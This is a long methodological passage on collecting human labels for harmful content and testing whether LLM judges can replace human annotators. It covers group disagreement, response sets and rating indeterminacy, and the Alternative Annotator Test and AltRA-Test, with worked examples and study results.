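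The first gold label is right if it should measure what most users think and group B makes up a fifth of them, but wrong if it should measure group B's judgement. The result also depends on whom the recruiter chooses. With 50 people from each group and the same opinions, the pooled rate would be (10 + 40) / 100 = 50%, a tie. Few projects have 100 labels to pool. If five annotators are drawn at random from a pool that is one-fifth group B, about a third of the panels will contain nobody from that group.

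Keeping each annotator's label and group preserves the difference between the two comments, which is lost if the file records only "not harmful". The researcher needs the individual records to report both rates, to reweight them if the sample doesn't match the population, and to check whether the 16 objections in group B came from attentive people. A moderator needs them to adopt another rule later without paying for new labels, such as reviewing any comment that most members of some group find harmful.

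### Inattention, ambiguity and principled difference

Researchers can't tell from a low agreement score why annotators disagreed. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. They concluded that problems that look alike in the results need different remedies. Retraining helps when an annotator ignored the instructions, but not when the text lacks the information needed to label it. They cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators, although an unclear task was the more likely cause.

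Inattentive annotators can be identified by their behaviour. Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long each annotator spent on each conversation (the median was 120 seconds) and counted how often each person took less than a half, a third or a quarter of the median. They removed people who were suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Neither test depends on whether someone agrees with the majority. A filter that removed frequent dissenters would have removed most of group B in the example above. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how competent each annotator is while allowing different groups to have different correct labels, so that a steady group difference doesn't count as incompetence.

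Another check is to ask the same person again. Someone who holds a view should mostly repeat it, unlike someone who clicked at random. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 language-technology papers reported such a test. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for how subjective they were, and their new scores correlated only 0.58 and 0.42 with their own earlier ones. Their second-round scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68).

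Even careful annotators can give different answers to a repeated item. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they saw the same item again shortly afterwards. People are more consistent about things they find very good or very bad than about things they rate in the middle of the scale. Stable answers also don't prove attention, since an annotator could simply click "no" every time. Repeated items therefore work best alongside a few items whose answer nobody seriously disputes.

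A researcher can test whether disagreement comes from an ambiguous item by adding context. Annotators who see only the comment "Go home, nobody wants you here" may split evenly, because some imagine football fans teasing a visiting supporter and others imagine it addressed to a refugee. If the researcher shows them the post it answered and their labels converge, the missing context caused the split. If they learn that it was addressed to a refugee and still split, they probably disagree about what counts as harmful.

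Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-4o write a preceding comment and a reply for each post, in a harmful and a benign version, and then collected new labels. With the added context, members of the group discussed and outsiders agreed more on posts about Asian and Black people, but less on posts about the other six groups. The invented context may have changed what a post meant, so real threads would be a better test.

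A principled difference should persist when other people from the same groups label the same items. In the example above, the gap between 20% and 80% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But a real gap in one sample may still not generalise. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) randomly halved the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, an international dataset of offensive comments, and analysed each half separately. Only about half of the effects found in one half also appeared in the other. Women tended to rate posts with slurs about prostitution as more offensive in both halves, but a pattern among Egyptian annotators appeared in only one.

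Researchers can also repeat the whole collection with new annotators. In *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023), agreement on one video-labelling task was similarly low each time. Such stable disagreement suggests that the cause lies in the material or in people's views rather than in one unreliable group of annotators. To tell these two causes apart, researchers still need added context or the annotators' own explanations. Rastogi and colleagues made explanations optional and received 5,372.

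### Whom to recruit

The content should guide which annotators a project recruits. Maurer and colleagues suggest that many women of different backgrounds should label posts containing slurs against women, while items that nobody disputes need fewer labels, which can come from anyone. A project can find the disputed items with a small pilot using a mixed group of annotators, then spend most of its budget on those items. The pilot has to include members of the groups discussed, or items that only they object to will appear undisputed.

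Lived experience matters most when the label is meant to capture a group's own judgement, or when recognising the harm takes knowledge that outsiders lack, as with reclaimed slurs and condescending praise. Training matters more when the label depends on facts or on a detailed policy. Being disabled may well help an annotator notice that a chatbot's dosage advice is patronising, but judging whether the advice is dangerous takes medical training. Some items need both kinds of annotator. Averaging a pharmacist's verdict with a patient's reaction would measure neither, so the project should store them as two separate labels.

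Experts are not always stricter than other annotators. They flagged more than the crowd did in DICES, but in the image study, annotators trained in safety policy passed many "bias" images that the diverse panel found harmful. The scoring method made that result somewhat more likely, because Rastogi and colleagues used the higher of each person's two scores, one for harm to themselves and one for harm to others.

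Whether annotators are asked for their own reaction or for other people's affects what diverse recruitment can achieve. When the question changed from "How harmful do you find this?" to how harmful others would find it, the chance that a Black annotator gave a higher score than a white one fell from 57% to 53%. *Just a strange pic* (2025) also finds that the gap between annotators' scores for themselves and for others was larger among white annotators than among other annotators. A project that recruits members of a group for their own reactions should ask for those reactions, not for guesses about other people's.

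### How many labels are enough

Suppose that four of five people from a group call a comment harmful. The observed rate is 80%, and its standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 5) = 0.18

or 18 percentage points. The usual margin of two standard errors would run past 100%, so the table uses the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples that stays within the possible range.

| People from the group | Call it harmful | 95% interval for the group's rate |
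|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 38% to 96% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |

Even when most of five annotators object, only a minority of their group might. Five labels are more useful if the researcher only wants to know which way the group leans. The majority of five matches the majority of the group 94% of the time when the true rate is 80%, but only 68% of the time when it is 60%. These figures assume that the five are a random sample of the group, which volunteers on a website are not.

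If the aim is a stable average score and not a rate for each group, a pilot can set the number. *PainterBench* (2026), a test in which people rate drawings, uses a formula that carries over. Let ρ be the expected correlation between two annotators' ratings of the same item. The average of k ratings reaches a reliability of 0.75, meaning that it would correlate about that well with the average of a second panel of the same size, when

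k ≥ 3(1 − ρ) / ρ

The formula gives 4.5 for ρ = 0.4, so five ratings are enough. It gives 12 for ρ = 0.2 and 27 for ρ = 0.1. It treats all disagreement as noise around one average. Twelve ratings from group A may give a very reliable score but leave group B's view unknown.

If fifty people from each of six groups labeled 1,000 comments, the project would need 300,000 labels, more than most can buy. A project can instead estimate group rates for each comment in a smaller subset, or estimate only each group's average across many comments, which needs fewer labels per comment. But the number of people also matters. If the same five members of a group each label 400 comments, the project has 2,000 labels but only five people's opinions.

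*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many human labels it takes to detect the worse of two models. It resampled real ratings to simulate the comparison, with 30% of one model's answers scrambled. On a toxicity dataset in which the same people had labelled batches of 20 comments, 500 labels seemed enough to compare accuracy when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 were needed when it took them into account. Real models often differ by less than the two in the simulation, and detecting a smaller difference would take more labels.

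Whether a fixed budget should go to more items or more labels per item depends on how the labels will be used. When Pandita and colleagues scored models on the majority label in the toxicity data, one label per item was the best use of the budget. When they compared average ratings on DICES, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 labels, with 100 for each item. In earlier simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, comparing average ratings required at least 25 annotators per item. Three to five labels per item are therefore reasonable for a majority label on clear content but a poor choice for measuring how opinion divides.

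### What to record

These analyses are possible only if the dataset links each label to a person. Every annotator should have an anonymous identifier that stays the same across items, and the dataset should list each label separately, with its time and batch. Maurer and colleagues found no batch identifiers in any of their four datasets. The dataset should also record the recruitment platform, the exact question, the guideline version, and how many annotators were removed and why.

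The personal details worth collecting depend on the content being annotated. Projects commonly collect age, gender and ethnicity, but Sap and colleagues' results suggest adding a few questions about relevant beliefs. Experience of being a target of abuse may also matter. Combinations of these details can identify someone in a small group, so a project may have to publish them in broader categories than it collects. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) offers a standard field for annotator demographics and uses DICES as its example. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) found that papers at major conferences report on annotators sparsely and inconsistently.

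### The case against calling human labels gold

Supporters of replacement can object that all this describes an ideal, and that the human labels people buy are too poor to serve as the standard for a judge. Part of the evidence is that some crowd workers seem to use LLMs themselves. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of LLM use, such as pasted answers. They suspected LLM use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and by 84% on Mechanical Turk. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds, and 44 of them had noticed LLM-written responses.

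A project whose annotators use LLMs pays human prices for an LLM judge whose model and prompt it didn't choose. It would do better to run its own judge openly. However, both studies concern written answers, and people may be less likely to ask a chatbot when they only have to tick a box. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm their suspicions of LLM use with certainty. Better data collection can prevent much of this problem. The choice of platform made a tenfold difference, and Xu and Malkin detected no LLM use in a Prolific group that they had simply asked to avoid it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk was less successful because it lowered the quality of the answers.

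Attentive annotators have biases too. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred assertive answers, that assertiveness distorted how they marked errors, and that their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Elangovan and colleagues attribute such results to a general tendency to believe what is easy to read, and recommend splitting a text into single facts and checking each one. This should work for factual labels but suits harm labels less well, because people react partly to tone, and polite phrasing may actually make a remark less hurtful to the people it concerns.

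The annotator pools are also narrow. In Sap and colleagues' larger study, 85% of participants were white and 59% were liberal. DICES-350 and *ModelCitizens* used only people living in the United States. With enough money and effort, researchers can balance the proportions, as the 30 balanced groups in the image study show, but they can't fully eliminate self-selection. The members of a group who do paid tasks online may differ from those who don't, and quotas for age or ethnicity won't reveal that difference.

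The last objection is that a demographic group's average is a crude guide to how any one member will label. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) describes a model trained to predict each annotator's toxicity labels. Adding the annotators' demographics did not significantly improve its predictions. Maurer and colleagues found something similar in two of their datasets. Once their statistical model allowed each annotator a personal tendency to rate high or low, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. Traits mattered in combination with the content. For example, older annotators reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words. The statistical model is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so these results don't rule out overall group differences.

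Better data collection can measure variation within a group more precisely, but it cannot remove it. In the example with two groups, four of the 20 members of group B did not find the first comment harmful, so the label "harmful to group B" is wrong about them, just as the gold label was wrong about the other 16. A judge that learned to answer "harmful" whenever group B is the target would make that mistake on every such comment. This is a reason to compare judges with the spread of a group's answers as well as its majority answer.

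## Collecting labels when more than one answer is reasonable

Recording every annotator's label shows how annotators disagree with each other. The record can still mislead if each annotator must choose only one label, because a person can find two labels reasonable for the same comment.

Suppose someone posts a photo of a badly parked car and gets the reply "Nice parking. Did your guide dog do it?" An annotator could read this as non-toxic teasing between friends or as a toxic joke about blind people. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy, meaning that the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a person or a model may consider more than one rating correct. An earlier workshop paper, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024), traces it to missing context and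 poorly defined concepts. Rating indeterminacy differs from disagreement between people, because a hundred annotators could all think both labels are reasonable, but they would look divided if each had to pick one.

A forced-choice question makes the rater pick exactly one option. The alternative is to collect a response set, where the rater marks every reasonable option. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, includes both kinds of prompt for judging toxicity. Both offer "very toxic", "toxic" and "not toxic" with the same definitions, but one asks for the one option that best applies and the other asks for all options that could reasonably apply.

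### How response sets become forced choices

With only two labels, "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater can have three response sets: only "toxic", only "not toxic", or both. Guerdan and colleagues relate these sets to the labels a researcher sees by the equation

O = Fθ

Here θ (theta) is the distribution over response sets, meaning the share of raters who have each set. F contains the chance that a rater picks each option from each set, and O is the resulting distribution of forced choices. For two labels, the equation comes down to

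share choosing "toxic" = share who accept only "toxic" + f × share who accept both

where f is the chance that a rater who accepts both labels picks "toxic". The same equation describes an automated judge, because its answers can vary when a researcher runs it repeatedly on one item. Guerdan and colleagues ran each model ten times per item.

The table gives invented figures for the guide dog comment.

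| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | f | Forced choice of "toxic" | "Toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.25 | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | n/a | 40% | 40% |

Judge A has the same response sets as the people but chooses differently when it accepts both labels. People who accept both usually give the commenter the benefit of the doubt and choose "toxic" only 25% of the time, so 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 40% of all the people choose "toxic". Judge A chooses "toxic" 75% of the time in those cases, which gives 30 + 0.75 × 40 = 60%. The majority labels are therefore opposite, and a standard validation would count judge A as wrong.

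Judge B chooses "toxic" 40% of the time, the same rate as people. But it includes "toxic" in only 40% of its response sets, while 70% of people think it would be a reasonable label.

Hiring more annotators would not reveal the problem with judge B, because many different response sets produce the 40% figure and more annotators would only measure it more precisely. Even knowing that f is 0.25 would not help, because 40 + 0.25 × 0 is also 40. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the distribution of response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have a separate option for every possible response set. Keeping the whole distribution of forced choices instead of the majority label therefore doesn't solve the problem.

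### Filtering content and estimating how common it is

A company might use a toxicity judge to decide which chatbot replies to block, or to estimate what share of replies are toxic. Both uses need a cutoff, which Guerdan and colleagues call τ (tau), for the minimum share of raters who must include "toxic" in their response sets for a reply to count as toxic. With a cutoff of 50%, the guide dog comment counts as toxic. A company that wants to block only what nearly everyone could call toxic might choose 80%, and the comment would not be blocked.

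Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are clearly toxic, 700 are clearly harmless, and 200 divide opinion exactly as the guide dog comment does. People and both judges agree on the other 800.

| | Toxic by majority of forced choices | Toxic by response sets, 50% cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 300 |
| Judge A | 300 | 300 |
| Judge B | 100 | 100 |

Judge B matches people's forced-choice labels on every reply and judge A on only 80% of them, so a company would normally choose judge B. But if the company wanted to block whatever most people could reasonably call toxic, judge B would let 200 such replies through. It would also estimate the share of toxic replies at 10% instead of 30%. Statistical methods that correct a judge's estimate with human labels would not help if those labels were forced choices, because they would wrongly lower judge A's estimate from 30% to 10%.

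A judge can also be good at estimating the share of toxic replies but bad at deciding which replies to block. If it wrongly blocks 50 replies and wrongly allows 50 others, its estimate of the toxic share is exactly right, although 100 of its decisions are wrong. Guerdan and colleagues therefore measure separately how often the judge and people make the same allow-or-block decision and how much their estimates of the toxic share differ.

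### Tests on eleven rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. For each measure of agreement, they picked the top-scoring judge and checked how well it would filter content or estimate prevalence. The judges chosen by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The figure was 34% in the paper's earlier version, which covered five models on one toxicity dataset. On toxicity, the best judge was o3-mini, which ranked only fourth under the forced-choice method, according to the paper's code repository.

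The 31% figure is a worst case. When the task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, choosing a judge by Cohen's kappa gave the same result as checking prevalence estimates directly. But when the task was judging the fluency of summaries, choosing by one forced-choice measure gave a judge whose error in estimating the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points larger than the best judge's.

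These mistakes arise because judges break ties differently. Guerdan and colleagues prompted each model in both formats to estimate a quantity called β (beta). On a toxicity task, β is the chance that a rater who chose "not toxic" also considers "toxic" reasonable. On a fluency task with the labels "fluent" and "not fluent", β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models. In a simulation of 50 judges, all the agreement measures led to about equally good choices of judge when people and judges tended to break ties the same way, but measures based on majority labels often led to poor choices when they tended to break ties in opposite ways.

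The main weakness of the evidence is that no people gave response sets in these experiments. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers reconstructed human response sets by assuming various values of β, within the range they had measured in the models. The losses grew as the assumed β rose. The 31% is therefore what a project could lose if people break ties in the assumed ways, which still has to be tested. Only one of the 11 tasks, toxicity, is human-sensitive, and the researchers deliberately sampled contested comments for it. A validation set of ordinary comments would probably produce smaller errors.

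Still, if raters had to choose one label, their agreement with a judge is weaker evidence about whether it can replace them, whether that agreement is high or low. Low agreement counts for less against the judge because it may be like judge A.

### Choosing a format

With two labels, the simplest remedy is to add a third option, "both are reasonable", and tell raters to use it whenever they would accept either label. The option needs this definition because raters who find the comment mildly toxic or don't understand it would also choose a bare "maybe". In the simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

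Extra options soon become impractical as the number of labels grows, because k labels have 2ᵏ − 1 possible response sets, or seven for three labels and 31 for a five-point scale. Tick boxes work better when there are many labels, but a few ratings per item can't show how people are distributed over 31 sets, so the researchers reduced the five-point summary ratings to two categories. Response sets are also useful when a project hasn't chosen its cutoff, or when other people will reuse the labels under a different policy.

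Guerdan and colleagues expect that response sets may make simple questions easier, since raters no longer have to choose between two acceptable answers. Questions with many options probably take longer, because raters have to consider each one. They didn't measure either effect.

If the label should show whether content breaks a rule, whoever owns the rule can instead decide how to break ties. The guidelines might say, "If the remark could reasonably be friendly or hostile, label it toxic." Annotators and judges who follow this have an f of 1, so a forced choice gives 30 + 1 × 40 = 70% directly.

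A forced choice is easier to defend when the label is meant to measure a population's judgement. Someone who sees both readings of a comment and still picks "not toxic" may be expressing a real view about how to treat doubtful remarks, though Guerdan and colleagues treat such tie-breaking as a distortion. Moderators also have to choose between keeping and removing a comment. A project can collect both kinds of information by asking annotators to mark every label they find reasonable and then, with one more click, the one they would choose if they had to.

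On human-sensitive tasks, "Which of these labels would you yourself accept?" is probably a safer first question than "Which labels could reasonably apply?" The latter may lead annotators to guess what other people would accept, and such guesses narrowed the gap between Black and white annotators in Rastogi and colleagues' study.

### Comparing a judge with response sets

To combine the response sets for an item, a researcher calculates the share of raters who include each option. These shares needn't add up to 100%. For the guide dog comment, 70% of raters include "toxic" and 70% include "not toxic". Where groups may differ, the researcher should also calculate the shares for each group. The researcher then asks the judge the same response-set question several times and calculates the corresponding shares from its answers.

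Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the two with the mean squared error. For each item, the researcher squares the difference on every option and adds the squares, then averages the totals over all items. On the guide dog comment:

Judge A: (0.7 − 0.7)² + (0.7 − 0.7)² = 0

Judge B: (0.7 − 0.4)² + (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.10

Lower error is better, so this measure correctly ranks judge A higher. In the experiments, selecting judges by this measure also produced better choices than selecting them by any forced-choice measure, at every assumed value of β. This result partly reflects how the researchers defined success, because they also used response sets to define good filtering and good prevalence estimates. A team that wants to predict forced choices has less reason to use the measure. If a team already knows its cutoff and how it will use the judge, it can skip general agreement measures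 and check how often the judge makes the right decision at that cutoff.

### Using an existing forced-choice dataset

A project that already has forced choices doesn't need to label everything again. It can ask for both formats on a small subset, and the code repository suggests that about 100 paired ratings are enough. The paired ratings give an estimate of β. In the guide dog example, 60 of 100 people choose "not toxic", and 30 of those 60 also accept "toxic", so β is 0.5. If everyone who chooses "toxic" also accepts it, then

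share accepting "toxic" = share choosing "toxic" + β × share choosing "not toxic"

which gives 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70, the correct figure.

But applying one β to every comment is risky. If only 2% of people call a harmless comment toxic, the same formula gives 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.51, and the comment passes the 50% cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues used a single value for each task and found that this worked almost as well as knowing the true relation. However, they had constructed the human response sets in the same way, with one value per task, so their test could not reveal this problem. A project should estimate β separately for contested and nearly unanimous comments, which may take more than 100 paired ratings.

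If researchers can't collect new ratings, they can try a range of values for β. The guide dog comment passes the 50% cutoff once β reaches about 0.17, so its label depends heavily on the unknown value of β. The ranking of the judges may be more stable. If the same judge comes first at every plausible value, not knowing β doesn't affect which judge to choose.

The last resort is to compare the distributions of forced choices instead of the majority labels. The code repository recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The earlier version of the paper favoured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first, but its text and one of its figures are inconsistent about which order works better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in either order, but it would still give judge B a perfect score on the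 guide dog comment.

### Assumptions about the annotators

The equation O = Fθ leaves out carelessness. The full version is

O = F(Eθ*)

where θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would consistently give if they were careful, and E contains the chances that a rater's mistakes turn one set into another. Guerdan and colleagues assume that every rater has the same error rates, and that raters with the same response set for an item break ties in the same way.

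The assumption about ties is doubtful for human-sensitive tasks. Blind annotators who recognize both readings of the guide dog comment may choose "toxic" more often than sighted annotators who do. An estimate of β from mostly sighted people would then be wrong for blind people. A project can estimate β for each group, but it needs paired ratings from each.

Unequal or frequent human errors may matter less for choosing a judge than for estimating how common a label is. In the simulations, careless answers seldom changed the ranking of judges by mean squared error, since every judge was scored against the same flawed ratings. Those answers did distort estimates of prevalence, especially when the mistakes leaned towards one answer. A project that reports prevalence therefore still needs attention checks, whichever format it uses.

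Guerdan and colleagues warn that one to three ratings per item generally show too little of the range of reasonable answers for any agreement measure to choose a judge well. Their method also requires a fixed list of options, so a project that scores toxicity from 1 to 100 would first have to divide the scale into a few categories.

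## Testing whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator

Once a project has human labels in a suitable format, it can compare them with the judge's labels. Whether the judge is good enough depends on how often a typical annotator matches the majority label, because people seldom match it perfectly either. A judge that matches it on 80% of comments is a good substitute if a typical annotator matches it on 75%, but a poor one if a typical annotator matches it on 95%.

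In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) criticize the usual practice of counting exact matches without correcting for chance. A replacement test instead uses people as the standard, comparing the judge with one more human annotator.

### Leaving out one annotator at a time

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a five-step test that needs at least three annotators. They recommend using 50 to 100 items.

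1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators gave the same label as that person, and what share gave the same label as the judge.
2. Count how often the judge's share was at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's was at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract a margin, ε (epsilon), from the person's result to allow for the higher cost of human labels. Test whether the judge's result is significantly larger than what remains.
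4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for the number of tests.
5. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three annotators call a comment hateful and a fourth, Dana, doesn't. The judge also labels it hateful. When Dana is left out, the judge matches all three remaining annotators and Dana matches none, so the judge does better. When any of the other three is left out, that person and the judge each match two of the three remaining annotators, so they tie.

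Now suppose that over 100 comments the judge does better than Dana on 15, Dana does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge is at least as good on 80% of comments and Dana on 85%, which gives Dana a lead of 5 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, so the lead is within the margin. But the judge also has to show that the lead is unlikely to be larger than the margin in truth. The standard error of the lead is 0.059, so

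t = (0.05 − 0.10) / 0.059 = −0.8

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20, and the judge doesn't win. For experts, ε is 0.2. If Dana were an expert with exactly the same labels, t would be −2.5 and the p-value under 0.01, and the judge would probably win.

The larger margin makes sense where an expert's label is just an expensive way of getting the right answer. It makes less sense for members of a small community. They may be as hard to recruit as experts, but a project recruits them because it wants to measure their judgement, and a generous margin accepts a worse measurement because the right one costs more. (Researchers can choose a smaller margin, and 0.15 is the value for trained annotators who aren't experts.)

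The correction in the fourth step matters because each additional annotator gives the judge another chance to win by luck. The tests also depend on each other, since Dana's labels affect everyone else's results. Calderon and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which keeps the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. With three annotators, a judge that has to beat two of them needs two p-values of at most 0.018, or all three of at most 0.027, instead of the usual 0.05.

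The researchers tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of these, at least one model passed with at least one way of prompting. The dataset closest to a human-sensitive task was LGBTeen, in which four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. With the margin of 0.2 used for experts, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each beat three of the four. With a margin of 0.1, the best judge failed no matter how many items the researchers used. A single pass for "emotional support" would also have hidden differences between the ten qualities the experts had rated. All the models did well on whether a reply was sensitive, but all failed on four other qualities. The qualities they struggled with often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

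Calderon and colleagues also prove that, for categories such as "hateful" and "not hateful", the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority label, since no annotator can then do better than the judge on any item. In the earlier example, 16 of 80 people in group A and 16 of 20 in group B called a comment harmful. The ideal judge would label it "not harmful", and the test cannot penalize it for ignoring group B.

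### When hateful comments are rare

Because ties count in the judge's favour, the standard version of the test can pass a useless judge when one label is rare. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 comments, 10 of them hateful, and a judge labels every comment "not hateful". The judge ties with each expert on 90 comments and loses on 10. Each expert therefore leads by 10 points, which is within the expert margin of 20 (t = −3.3), so the judge beats all three despite finding no hateful comments. With only 5 hateful comments, it would pass even with the crowd-worker margin.

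Projects that look for hate speech should use the version of the test that Calderon and colleagues modified for unbalanced labels. A validation set with plenty of hateful comments would also help.

High raw agreement can also hide such misses. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had people and LLMs check pairs of sentences from a grammar test. The LLMs agreed with the human majority on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But 5.5% of the pairs belonged to a category the checks were meant to catch, and the LLMs caught only 9% to 20% of these, while a single person caught 47%. Grammar isn't a human-sensitive task, but harmful content is often as rare as these pairs were.

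### Replacing one label in each panel

The Alternative Annotator Test follows each annotator across many items, so it requires a record of who gave which label. This is often impossible with large crowdsourced datasets. The 7,912 annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, for instance, each labelled only about six of the items available for testing. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) therefore designed a test that ignores annotators' identities. The team includes all three people who developed the earlier test.

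AltRA-Test works with panels of k labels per item, usually three. The researcher draws items at random from the validation set, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. For each item drawn, the researcher picks k human labels, then makes a second panel by replacing one of them at random with the judge's label. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, giving a score of R_h for the all-human panels and R_m for the mixed panels. The difference R_m − R_h shows whether the judge raised or lowered agreement. The researcher repeats the procedure several hundred times, a technique called the bootstrap, to measure how much the difference varies with the choice of items and labels.

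The judge may lower agreement by a limited amount:

margin = c × (k_c / k) × (1 − R_h)

Here 1 − R_h is the disagreement among people, and c is the largest proportional increase in it that the researcher will accept, normally 0.1. The panel size for which the researcher chose c is k_c. With k = k_c = 3 and R_h = 0.40, the margin is

0.1 × (3 / 3) × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06

If the mixed panels have an agreement of 0.36, the judge has lowered agreement by 0.04, which is within the margin of 0.06. Adding the margin to the difference gives an adjusted gap of −0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02.

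Each repetition produces an adjusted gap. Because a positive gap may be luck, the judge passes only if the 5% quantile of these gaps, the value that 5% of them fall below, is above zero. If the gaps centre on 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the 5% quantile is roughly 0.02 − 1.645 × 0.01 = 0.004, and the judge passes. With a standard deviation of 0.03, it is about −0.03, and the judge fails. A larger validation set reduces the spread, so an acceptable judge is more likely to pass.

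The factor k_c / k adjusts the margin for panel size, because one label among ten affects agreement less than one among three. With panels of ten, the margin in the example shrinks to 0.1 × (3 / 10) × 0.60 = 0.018. Without this adjustment, a poor judge could pass because the researcher used larger panels.

Because of the correction for chance, the test also rejects the judge that never finds hate. If three experts agree perfectly, R_h is 1 and the margin is zero. Putting the judge's "not hateful" into every panel would lower alpha from 1 to below 0.5, so the judge would clearly fail.

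Omar and colleagues chose c = 0.1 using simulations in which every item had a known correct label. Judges that made fewer errors than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Judges that made more errors passed about 1% of the time. With only two possible labels, the better judges passed 82% of the time even with 200 items, so a project that labels items as hateful or not should plan for a larger set.

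The simulations also covered sparse overlap, where few items share annotators. Pass rates hardly changed as the number of items per annotator went from one to all 200, because the calculation doesn't use annotators' identities. But the bootstrap resamples items and labels, not people, so if the same five people supplied every label, a pass means only that the judge compares well with those five.

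On the datasets where both tests could run, AltRA-Test and the older Alternative Annotator Test reached the same decision for 68 of 94 combinations of judge and dataset. On a dataset of ironic posts, nine judges passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test, while on the DICES-350 safety conversations, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. Neither test is consistently stricter, so a project team should choose its test and margin before looking at the results. Both tests compare single labels, so a judge can fail either one merely because it breaks ties differently from people.

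### Results on sensitive and ordinary tasks

Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model can process every format, so this gave 201 pairs of a judge and a dataset. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 pairs (35%). When each judge used its best prompt of up to five types, the figure rose to 95 (47%).

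The higher figure is somewhat inflated because trying several prompts on the same items gives a judge several chances to pass. The test's mathematical guarantee assumes that researchers choose the prompt independently of those items. A project can avoid the problem by choosing its prompt on one set of comments and running the test on another.

The full experiments used 300 items per dataset, but judges that passed with 300 usually also passed with about 100. With three labels per comment, a test on 100 comments needs only 300 human labels.

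The next table shows the results for seven of the text datasets, using the default prompt. Eleven judges took part in each.

| Dataset | What people rated | Agreement among people | Agreement with a judge in the panel | Judges that kept or raised agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 0.20 | 0.06 to 0.22 | 1 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.50 | 0 |
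| ConvAbuse | Severity of abuse in chatbot conversations | 0.72 | 0.41 to 0.73 | 2 |
| Scruples | Moral judgements on real-life anecdotes | 0.38 | 0.08 to 0.45 | 4 |
| CEBaB | Stars given in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | 11 |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | 0 |
| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | 0 |

No judge passed on Measuring Hate Speech with the default prompt, but four judges raised agreement on Scruples. Raising agreement isn't the same as passing. Across all the datasets, judges kept or raised agreement in 63 pairs and passed in 59 of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna passed on ConvAbuse with their best prompts, and four judges passed on DICES-350 with theirs.

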